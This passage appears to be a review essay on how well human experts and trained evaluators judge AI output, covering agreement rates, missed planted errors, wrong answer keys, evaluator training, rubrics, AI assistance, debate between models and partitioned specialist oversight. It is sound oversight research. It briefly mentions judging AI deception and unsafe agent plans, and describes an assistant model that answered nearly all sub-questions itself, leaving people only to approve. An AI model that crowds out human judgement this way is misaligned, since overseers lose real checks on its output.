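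Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare pairs of AI answers to questions from their own specialty, without knowing which system had written which. Doctors had originally typed the questions into OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. Physicians who saw the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23 to 0.38 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness and quality of sources, and 0.09 for how easy the answer would be to verify. About two-thirds of the physicians saw the answers without their citations, which may explain the 0.09.

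The physicians also judged the longer of two answers more accurate more often than less accurate, whichever system wrote it. Longer answers may contain more correct information, but the physicians may also have been rewarding length itself. Feng and colleagues had no separate check on accuracy to distinguish between these explanations.

Agreement among experts varies even within medicine. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians scoring AI answers agreed 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% of the time on a set from an emergency room. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large set of graded AI answers to health questions.

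Experts agree least about research. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same report 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) asked two experts to compare 50 pairs of research questions, each with one question from a published paper and one written by GPT-5.5, and judge which was less obvious. One expert chose the published question in 78% of the comparisons and the other in 56%. They gave the same verdict in 60%. Given how often each expert chose each verdict, chance alone would produce 49% agreement, so their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.21.

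Experts also disagree about work that AI didn't produce. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers preferred the same paper in 61% of paired comparisons.

If one of two options really is better, these figures also indicate how accurate a single expert can be. Suppose every expert is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

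agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and therefore

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

| What the experts judged | Agreement between two experts | Implied accuracy of one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI answer to a clinical question is correct | 84% | 91% |
| Which piece of professional work is better (*GDPval*) | 71% | 82% |
| Which conference submission is better | 61% | 73% |
| Which AI-written research report is better | 58% | 70% |

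The true figures will be lower if experts tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes increase agreement. The last row means that someone who always picked the better report would agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time. Artiles and colleagues tested an AI judge that agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, about as often as a perfect judge would. But they used only ten pairs of reports, so the real figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

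### Facts, taste and forecasts

"Accuracy" may not be the right word for research reports. Two scientists who prefer different research questions may care about different things, whereas two physicians who disagree about whether a dose is safe can't both be right. A prediction that an idea will work is either right or wrong, but nobody knows which yet.

Experts can agree more about whether work is accurate than about whether it covers what matters. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses three experts' ratings of 1,600 summaries. Agreement between one expert and the other two, measured by alpha, averaged 0.75 on whether a summary was consistent with its source and 0.42 on whether it covered what was relevant.

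However, people can agree about some qualities they can't look up. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI systems. They agreed more about how far a reply soothed the user (kappa 0.80) than about how far it endorsed the user (kappa 0.40). A clear definition may matter as much for agreement as whether the question is factual.

Experts' disagreement about single cases matters less when the aim is to compare AI systems, because individual quirks partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. In the study of doctors' real questions, the physicians still preferred OpenEvidence's answers by a clear margin on all five qualities. Those quirks matter much more for a trainee, who gets feedback one case at a time.

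### How many errors do experts miss?

Agreement figures can't reveal errors that every expert misses. *EduPanel* measured missed errors directly by planting some. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score for each quality, with its reasons, and said how far they agreed. The researchers had changed some of these scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI system could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

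The experts objected to 44% of the wrong scores the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct ones. That is a d′ of about 1.1, lower than Evaluator B's 1.6. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which moved a score from one end of the scale to the other. The experts had the information they needed, because the researchers left out errors that nobody could check from the video.

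The experts seldom changed their own scores. This is partly good, since keeping your own score is often the right response to a wrong suggestion. But they were slightly less likely to revise when the AI score was correct (17%) than when it was a planted error (21%). If a school let the AI system's scores stand unless someone objected, more than half of the planted errors would get through.

All twelve experts accepted a mistaken explanation in a biology video, but the AI system caught the error. The narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I of meiosis, when it actually replicates before meiosis begins. One expert commented that they didn't know enough to judge the explanation. They were all experts in teaching, and checking this claim required knowledge of biology. But specialists also miss errors in their own subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*,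 scientists judging AI answers about papers they had written overlooked some subtle fabrications and citation errors.

### Teachers and the harsh AI grader

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece an even easier task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with its five answers already marked correct or incorrect and a grade of 5 out of 10. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too generous in the other, where only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5. The teachers then gave their own grade.

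Silicon Canals reports the averages from the paper's results table:

| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade attributed to a colleague | Grade attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 was too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| The 5 was too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points off. So teachers removed only about half the error on average, even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade. They removed less when they thought an AI system had given it. The difference is 0.2 points in the raw averages and 0.3 after statistical adjustments, which is the reported 22% increase. For generous grades, the label made no statistically significant difference.

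Goulas and colleagues think teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. After grading, the teachers rated the ability, fairness, responsibility, intentions and reasoning of whoever had given the 5. In a statistical analysis, the ratings of ability and responsibility explained more than half of the effect on harsh grades.

I find this explanation only partly convincing. The teachers rated the AI grader below the human one even when it was harsh, so if they were deferring to ability, they should have corrected the AI more. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou called this gap between what teachers said and what they did the study's most surprising finding. Silicon Canals adds that the ratings came after the grading, so teachers who had let a grade stand had a reason to think well of the grader. The researchers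 call the evidence on causes suggestive.

The study also doesn't show how many errors teachers would miss when grading a real set of exams. It was a short online survey with one exercise per teacher, and nobody's grade depended on it. Some teachers may also have given credit for effort, which would raise the grades they gave above 2 in the generous version regardless of what they thought of the 5.

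Some experts defer to AI too much, and others trust it too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A trainee who copied either group would learn to trust AI output too much or too little.

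### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can also be wrong when the model is right. Specialists wrote the solutions in *TheoPhysEval* for problems in their own areas, and many only had to adapt a calculation from one of their recent papers. Several still made subtle mistakes. After they corrected these mistakes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers also had to change the answer key to accept more than one answer for two problems that did not fully specify their conventions.

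The researchers found these mistakes by rechecking cases where Astra disagreed with the key. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, they would have had no reason to recheck that case.

Suppose a reference standard gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases. An evaluator who is always right will score 95%, while one who has learned to reproduce the standard, including its mistakes, will score 100% but be right only 95% of the time. An employer who hires the higher scorer will therefore choose the worse judge.

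More generally, if an evaluator has a true accuracy of a, the standard is wrong in a share e of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, then for yes-or-no verdicts

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e at 5%, someone who is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time. That may seem tolerable, but the damage is much greater when researchers measure how many errors an evaluator catches. Suppose the standard is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad answers, and a perfect evaluator judges 10,000 of them:

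| Share of answers that are really wrong | "Wrong" answers according to the standard | How many of those are really wrong | Perfect evaluator's measured hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 1% | 590 | 95 | 16% |

In the last row, the perfect evaluator seems to miss five out of six errors, because most of the "errors" are good answers that are wrongly marked as bad in the standard. Evaluating a more accurate model therefore requires a more accurate standard. *TheoPhysEval* fits this pattern, since most of Astra's apparent failures were mistakes in the answer key.

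A trainee who learned from the standard in the middle row would see 450 good answers labelled as bad, about a third of all the answers with that label. If those 450 have nothing in common, they will mostly slow the trainee's learning. But if the experts rejected them for a shared reason, such as an unfamiliar method, the trainee will learn to reject good answers for the same reason.

Experts share some leanings. Bao and colleagues asked 5,259 scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. The most cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of them, though they rated them no less novel, feasible or likely to be true. They knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may have influenced them, and they may also have had plenty of ideas of their own. A trainee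 who learned from their choices would learn something about established scientists' preferences as well as about good hypotheses.

### How to get a better standard

The usual remedy is to ask several experts. If their mistakes are independent, the accuracies implied by their agreement also determine how many experts a majority vote needs to be right about 95% of the time. Three physicians are more than enough to judge whether a clinical answer is correct, but judging which of two research reports is better would take fifteen experts per pair, which few employers would pay for.

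But a vote among the twelve teaching experts would have approved the error about meiosis. A settled verdict can also be wrong. In the German study, an extra physician's rating settled 92% of the 2,770 cases that were still unresolved, but nobody checked those verdicts against an independent answer. Panels can also disagree with each other. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a group of AI judges matched the original panel's scores more closely than a second human panel did when it rescored 30 cases.

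Some organisations may prefer to have one adjudicator review the experts' reasons and decide. In *EduPanel*, a researcher set the final reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and discussion along with the AI system's comments. The AI system was off by 0.55 points on average when measured against these scores, and by 0.85 when measured against the average of the experts' own unaided scores, about the same as a typical expert. The first difference is probably smaller both because the adjudicator learned of real errors from the AI system's comments, as with meiosis, and because those comments swayed the adjudicator's judgement. To limit that influence, an adjudicator can record a verdict before reading the AI system's comments, and then change it only for a reason they can check in a textbook or another independent source.

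For calculations, it's better to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the first solution or the AI system's answer. There are usually many ways to get a number wrong, so two people who reach the same number, one they couldn't have guessed, are probably both right unless they relied on the same faulty formula. An organisation that can't do this for every problem should recheck a random sample of the cases where the AI system and the answer key agree, as well as those where they disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements can reveal mistakes in the key that made the system look worse, but not ones that made it look better.

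The best way to test a forecast is to wait for the outcome. Artiles and colleagues had a system rank combinations of research ideas using only papers from before 2025, then checked which combinations appeared in papers published in 2025. The system's top 10,000, less than 1% of the possible combinations, included 31% of those that appeared. The same method could test an evaluator's predictions. But publication shows only that someone pursued an idea, not that the idea was good, and the researchers note that a stronger test would take years. Ideas that nobody tries also have no outcomes to check, so scientists who reject a good hypothesis may never find out that they were wrong.

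### Is "as good as an expert" a useful target?

Tests of how well people sort cases are more useful when the correct answer doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. In the X-ray experiments, surgeons had confirmed the hip fractures, so researchers could test radiologists and students against the same facts. A student could in principle have beaten the radiologists. If the only reference is another expert's opinion, a trainee who has surpassed the experts will score below them.

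When evaluators apply a marking scheme, matching the expert is the right aim almost by definition, because the people who wrote the scheme decided what earns credit. A realistic goal is to come as close to the senior marker's marks as experienced markers do. The scheme still needs checking, particularly if an AI system may give a correct answer that the scheme's writers did not expect.

For ranking, the target depends on how much experts agree. A newcomer who agreed with individual experts on 71% of *GDPval*'s comparisons would do as well as the experts themselves, which would be a worthwhile skill. For AI-written research reports, the same target is 58%, barely better than guessing. Training people on one expert's preferences between research reports would mostly teach them that expert's taste, so an employer should use a large panel's judgments or later results, or accept that no dependable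 standard exists yet.

Experts are a low standard for finding errors they haven't been warned about. If experts catch 44% of errors, a trainee who matches them still misses most of them. Employers should instead measure trainees against planted errors and answers that several people have worked out independently, and try to train them to do better than experts.

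## Do evaluators improve with practice on AI output, and can tools shorten the training?

The experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors, so employers will want evaluators who keep improving on the job. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice alone improves evaluators. They followed 25 people who spent four weeks labelling AI-written dialogues in which one speaker tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication specialists, whom the researchers counted as experts. The other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents.

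Everyone attended a session on the definitions. They then marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used in each dialogue, and wrote down the speaker's likely intentions and the possible consequences. They started with 30 dialogues, went on to about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. There was no reference standard, so nobody could tell them which labels were right.

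| | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per dialogue | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Certainty, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Agreement among experts (alpha) | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among non-experts (alpha) | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, experts | 2.28 | 3.27 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, non-experts | 2.45 | 2.51 |

People became faster and more certain, but their agreement barely increased. Alpha for all 25 people rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. The experts began to notice more consequences, and Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that practice may build competence mainly in people who already know the field. That may be right, but the experts' longer lists of consequences were not necessarily better.

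The researchers also used the labels as examples to teach language models. With 30 examples, the models' labels for the main batch of dialogues overlapped slightly more with the annotators' labels when the examples came from the second round rather than the first (0.536 instead of 0.521). But the same annotators had labelled the main batch after a question-and-answer session that followed the first round. If that session left them with a shared misunderstanding, their later labels would also have matched one another better.

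Annotators can easily become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. With practice, they remember the definitions and settle borderline cases by habit, which saves time and makes each decision feel easier. An annotator who decides early on that every compliment is flattery will soon work quickly and consistently, and nothing in the work will reveal the mistake.

Practice may help more when people can look up the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers use web searches to judge whether single sentences from Google's chatbot were accurate. They scored the workers against the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers. Workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave, after the same pool had practised on this and similar tasks in sessions of an hour or two. Practice may not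 explain the whole gain, because there was no control group and the better workers may have been more likely to stay. Still, the result suggests that a few hours of practice can improve a narrow checking skill.

### Short courses in spotting AI work

Most of the short courses that researchers have tested teach people to tell whether a person or an AI system made something. In 2021, Clark and others tried teaching this with text from GPT-3, using written instructions, annotated examples or side-by-side comparisons. Only the examples made a significant difference. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), untrained readers could not tell the GPT-3 text from human writing, and training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

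People learn to recognize AI text better when they get feedback on every answer. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. People who saw the right answer immediately after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who didn't. The feedback group's rate of improvement implies that their accuracy rose from about 55% at the start to about 74% at the end, although nobody had explained any cues to them.

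People who received no feedback were wrong more often than right when they felt most certain, while those who received it tended to be right when they were very confident. Many people seem to have assumed that the passage they found easier to read was written by a human, and feedback weakened this assumption. Milička and colleagues did not test whether the skill lasted.

Courses on AI-generated faces are even shorter. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained people for about five minutes, showing them typical faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and giving them feedback as they practised on ten faces. They tested ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Separate groups took the test with and without training.

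| | AI faces identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 |

Despite the rise from 31% to 51%, the trained people couldn't tell the two kinds of face apart. Their d′ was close to zero, and they also called about half of the real faces fake. Untrained people had done worse than chance because AI faces looked more real to them than real ones. Five minutes' training corrected that false impression but didn't give them a usable skill. The super-recognisers did gain a modest one. Gray and colleagues had no follow-up test, but they cite a 2024 study by Seabrooke and others in which the benefit of a similar course lasted at least 20 days.

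Even a perfect course in identifying AI text would not teach anyone to judge expert work. A doctor needs to know whether a suggested diagnosis is right, and a correct diagnosis can be full of AI mannerisms. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* mentions research in which people who write with language models every day identified AI text very accurately, but such people could still accept a false proof. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) similarly argues that if knowing AI wrote something doesn't change how people judge its credibility, education must also train them to evaluate the content.

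### A training programme

The value of immediate feedback carries over from these courses, but to give feedback on expert work, a trainer needs cases whose flaws experts have already found. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides about 2,400 usable cases from medicine, law, surgery, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. It includes both sound and flawed solutions. Experts wrote some of the flawed solutions and AI models produced others, and most of the flawed solutions come with the error's location or an explanation of it. In law and surgery, experts judged each solution sentence by sentence.

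A trainee would read a solution, decide whether it is sound, point to any mistake, and then immediately see the expert's explanation. Pointing to the mistake matters because people can reject a bad solution for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues include arguments that correctly call a computer program faulty but misidentify the fault. A trainee convinced by such an argument would pass a yes-or-no test but would probably fail on the next program.

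Practice sessions should be fairly short. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of people judging news texts, reports that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, as tired participants became more inclined to call everything fake. Legal memos take much longer to read than news items, so evaluators might tire after only a few.

Recruits then take a qualifying test on new cases. The test shouldn't use *FindTheFlaws*, because anyone can download the answers. It also needs to be long enough to estimate each recruit's hit rate. Evaluator B caught 6 of 10 errors, so B's true hit rate could be anywhere between 31% and 83%. Catching 30 of 50 would narrow the range to between 46% and 72%, which is still wide but would separate B from someone who catches one error in four. The test needs a similar number of sound solutions to measure false alarms. Some good recruits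 will fail, but this kind of selection worked well for the essay markers.

After that, the employer can plant errors in live work and remove them before the work goes to a client. Examination boards do something similar when they slip in scripts that a senior examiner has already marked. This gives evaluators feedback they would otherwise never get, but it is slow. An evaluator who judges 40 reports a week, with an error planted in one of every 20, sees two a week and needs about six months to see 50. Employers whose evaluators judge long pieces of work will have to rely more on separate practice cases.

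Evaluators should also retake the test when the model changes. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 37.2% of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model. A better model isn't always harder to detect, so evaluators can't tell from a model's quality whether old cues will still work. The trend is clearer for images. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of earlier research, found that AI images become harder to detect as they get more realistic and lose their visible faults.

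The parts of this programme have some support, but none of these studies tested them together on expert-level work. It is also unclear how often evaluators would need a refresher. The novices who learned to recognise abnormal mammograms lost their small gain in accuracy within about a week, while the people who learned to spot AI faces in the 2024 study kept theirs for at least 20 days.

### Rubrics written by experts

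A rubric can replace part of this training by listing what evaluators should look for. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI makes its rubrics. Senior practitioners judge specific AI answers and explain their verdicts, and a small group turns the recurring reasons into rules with examples. Other experts apply the rules independently, and if they keep disagreeing about a rule, the company rewrites it. A senior expert settles the remaining disagreements. The company then adjusts an AI judge until it reproduces the experts' verdicts.

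The company tried this on AI answers about the news. With one rubric, evaluators sort every cited source into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flag state-controlled outlets. Two experts who had not helped to write the rubric reached an alpha of 0.83 on the type of source and 0.69 on state control. Another rubric is a flowchart for judging whether an answer is politically neutral. The evaluator first decides what kind of question the user asked, because a one-sided answer is acceptable if the user requested one. Alpha was 0.72 on neutrality, but 0.65 on which way a biased answer leaned, just below the company's minimum of 0.67.

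These figures are high compared with the 58% raw agreement on AI-written research reports, but the experts also had an easier task, since most people can probably learn to tell a newspaper from a scientific journal. The company had not yet finished validating its third rubric, on factual accuracy, which evaluators would find hardest to apply. The experiment also doesn't show how well non-experts would do with the rubrics, or how much experts would have agreed without them.

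Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their expert-guided AI judge with judges that used rubrics written by AI coding agents. In identifying bad sources, the expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, while the others had 0.30 and 0.03. This suggests experts are still needed to write the rules, though better rules may account for only part of the difference. The company had repeatedly adjusted its own judge to match experts' labels, while the coding agents saw no labels and revised their work only once.

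The main weakness of a rubric is that work can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Gemini's answer about a nonexistent summit in Brussels cited real, credible sources, so it would score well on a rubric that only sorts sources by type.

### AI assistants for evaluators

In rater assistance, an AI system helps a person evaluate another system's output, for example by pointing out flaws or collecting evidence. Jain and colleagues built an assistant that divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence, selects quotations, explains whether each claim is accurate and gives a verdict. They showed different parts of its output to different groups of online workers. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, of which it judged 60.5% correctly. The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row.

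| What the workers saw | All 280 sentences | When the assistant was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Workers who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did best when the assistant was right and worst when it was wrong. Seeing only the quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A bonus for accuracy did not stop people from relying too much on the verdicts. This overreliance fits a warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, that people who get the answer along with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

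An assistant that supplies only evidence can replace some practice. With the quotations, workers judged 73.3% of the difficult sentences correctly. In the later wave, when the workers had more experience, they scored 74.1% on the same sentences without any help. The assistant therefore helped newer workers about as much as a few hours' practice would have. The quotations made no significant difference to the experienced workers' accuracy, and the full report with verdicts and confidence scores lowered it to 70.0%. An employer who introduces an assistant during training should check later whether it still helps. It may not save time either, since every version of the assistant made people slower.

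Jain and colleagues got their best overall result by accepting the AI system's verdict when it was confident and sending only the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people who could see the quotations. The AI's confident verdicts combined with these people's majority votes were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI system alone. However, the method saves work by leaving the confident verdicts unchecked, and the published figures imply that these included about 125 of the AI system's roughly 236 mistakes.

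Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested assistance on a much wider range of tasks, such as spotting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer from three people for each item. In one method of assistance, people saw three possible answers from an AI model, in random order, each with a reason. In the other, the model split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

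| Items judged correctly | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three suggested answers, items the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Divided task, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Divided task, items the model got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people corrected far fewer of the model's errors but became more accurate when the model was right. The effect also appeared in a set of detailed unsafe plans, where mistakes could do real harm. People judged 89.7% of these plans correctly without assistance, compared with 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with the divided task. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the methods, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

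Showing people several answers was meant to keep them from simply accepting the model's top answer, but it seldom did. On a set of questions about deceptive AI behaviour, when the top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

Shi and colleagues also calculated how much a better method could gain. Unassisted people were right and the model Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so always knowing which to trust would raise accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. But when the researchers used confidence scores to choose between the two, as Jain and colleagues had, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two. Choosing by confidence helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong and people do better than the model in those cases.

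AI critiques, which list the flaws in a piece of work, have a different weakness. In 2025, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, in *Help Me Write a Story*, damaged short stories by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or repeatedly translating the story into German and back. They asked several models for feedback on about 1,300 stories, including the undamaged originals. The feedback was mostly accurate, but it often missed the biggest problem and commented on something minor instead. Those models are now well out of date, and current ones are probably much better at this. Even so, an evaluator who confirms three real but trivial flaws may feel they have checked the work thoroughly.

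### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. This is meant to let non-experts judge questions they couldn't answer themselves, because each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. For example, if one system misapplies an exception to the hearsay rule, the other can quote the exception and show why it doesn't fit the facts. The judge can then assess that specific disagreement instead of searching the whole answer for errors.

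Jain and colleagues tested a simple version of debate. Workers saw two full reports from the assistant, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. They judged 64.9% of the difficult sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% for people without help, which was not a significant difference. People who saw only search results and quotations did significantly better than those who saw the debate. The debate didn't make people rely too much on the assistant, but it also didn't help them when the assistant was right, so they may have ignored it.

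In this experiment, neither side could answer the other's arguments. But Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier research that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a text only they can read, and that extra rounds add little otherwise. This benefit is narrower than it may seem, because a debater can simply quote a hidden text, but to explain a step in algebraic geometry they have to teach the judge the mathematics behind it.

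Debate could also fail on the hardest questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that AI systems may reach some answers by rules of thumb that they can't fully explain. The system defending the truth then loses much of its advantage, and both sides may do better with misleading arguments. Judges could still choose the right answer fairly often while accepting bad reasons for it. To detect this, researchers would need cases where experts have already identified the real flaw.

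### Splitting the work among specialists

The twelve teaching experts who accepted a false statement about meiosis needed a biologist's knowledge, which a course in evaluating videos would not have taught them. An employer could instead divide the work so that each person judges only what they know. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes a way to do this even if nobody understands the whole task. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient, but can often say that it isn't a heart condition.

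Such partial answers can be enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy. Suppose each case has five possible diagnoses from five specialties, and only one is right. An organiser picks one of the five at random and asks that specialist whether they can rule it out. Take the cases in which they can. If the AI system's diagnosis is wrong, it is one of four wrong diagnoses, so there is a one-in-four chance that it is the one the specialist ruled out. If q is the share of these cases in which the specialist ruled out the AI system's diagnosis, then

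accuracy = 1 − 4q

If q is 5%, for example, the system's accuracy is about 80%. With K possible diagnoses, the 4 becomes K − 1.

The estimate needs many cases because the formula multiplies random error as well. With 100 cases and a q of 5%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, compared with about 8 if someone knew all 100 right answers. The formula also multiplies the specialists' mistakes, so wrongly ruling out a correct diagnosis from the AI system lowers the estimate four times as much as one wrong entry in an ordinary answer key. And the method estimates how often the system is right without showing which of the remaining diagnoses a doctor can trust.

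Dividing the review among specialists simplifies training because each person has to learn only one kind of exclusion. But specialists who each approve their own part can miss a problem that arises between the parts, such as a dangerous combination of two drugs.

An AI system can also divide a question into smaller ones, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment, but it may answer too many of them itself. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model answered 96% of the smaller questions. In 86.5% of sessions, it answered all of them, and the person only had to review its answers.

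### Do evaluators lose their skill if they rely on AI?

An assistant can cause an evaluator to miss an error without doing lasting damage to their skill. To find out whether the skill declines, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant for weeks or months and then test everyone without it, which none of these experiments did.

The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. Many workers in Jain and colleagues' study used an AI assistant between the first and last waves, and the pool's accuracy without assistance still rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, so a few hours of assisted work didn't prevent the group from improving. But the researchers did not compare workers who had used the assistant with those who hadn't, and a few hours of assisted work is very different from several years of it in a job.

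Tools that fill in answers for the evaluator are still a concern, because people need practice to acquire a skill and probably also to keep it. An evaluator who reviews answers the AI system has already filled in gets practice at approving them and, if the system is usually right, little experience of finding real errors. A newcomer who starts with such a tool may never develop the skill, and this would be hard to notice because their assisted verdicts would look much like everyone else's.

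A sensible precaution is to have evaluators record their own verdict before they see the assistant's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which such a rule reduced excessive reliance on AI. It also keeps evaluators in practice, and by planting errors in the work, the employer can track how well they judge without help. If someone's own verdicts get worse while their final verdicts stay as good, they are relying on the assistant to make up for lost skill and need more practice without it.
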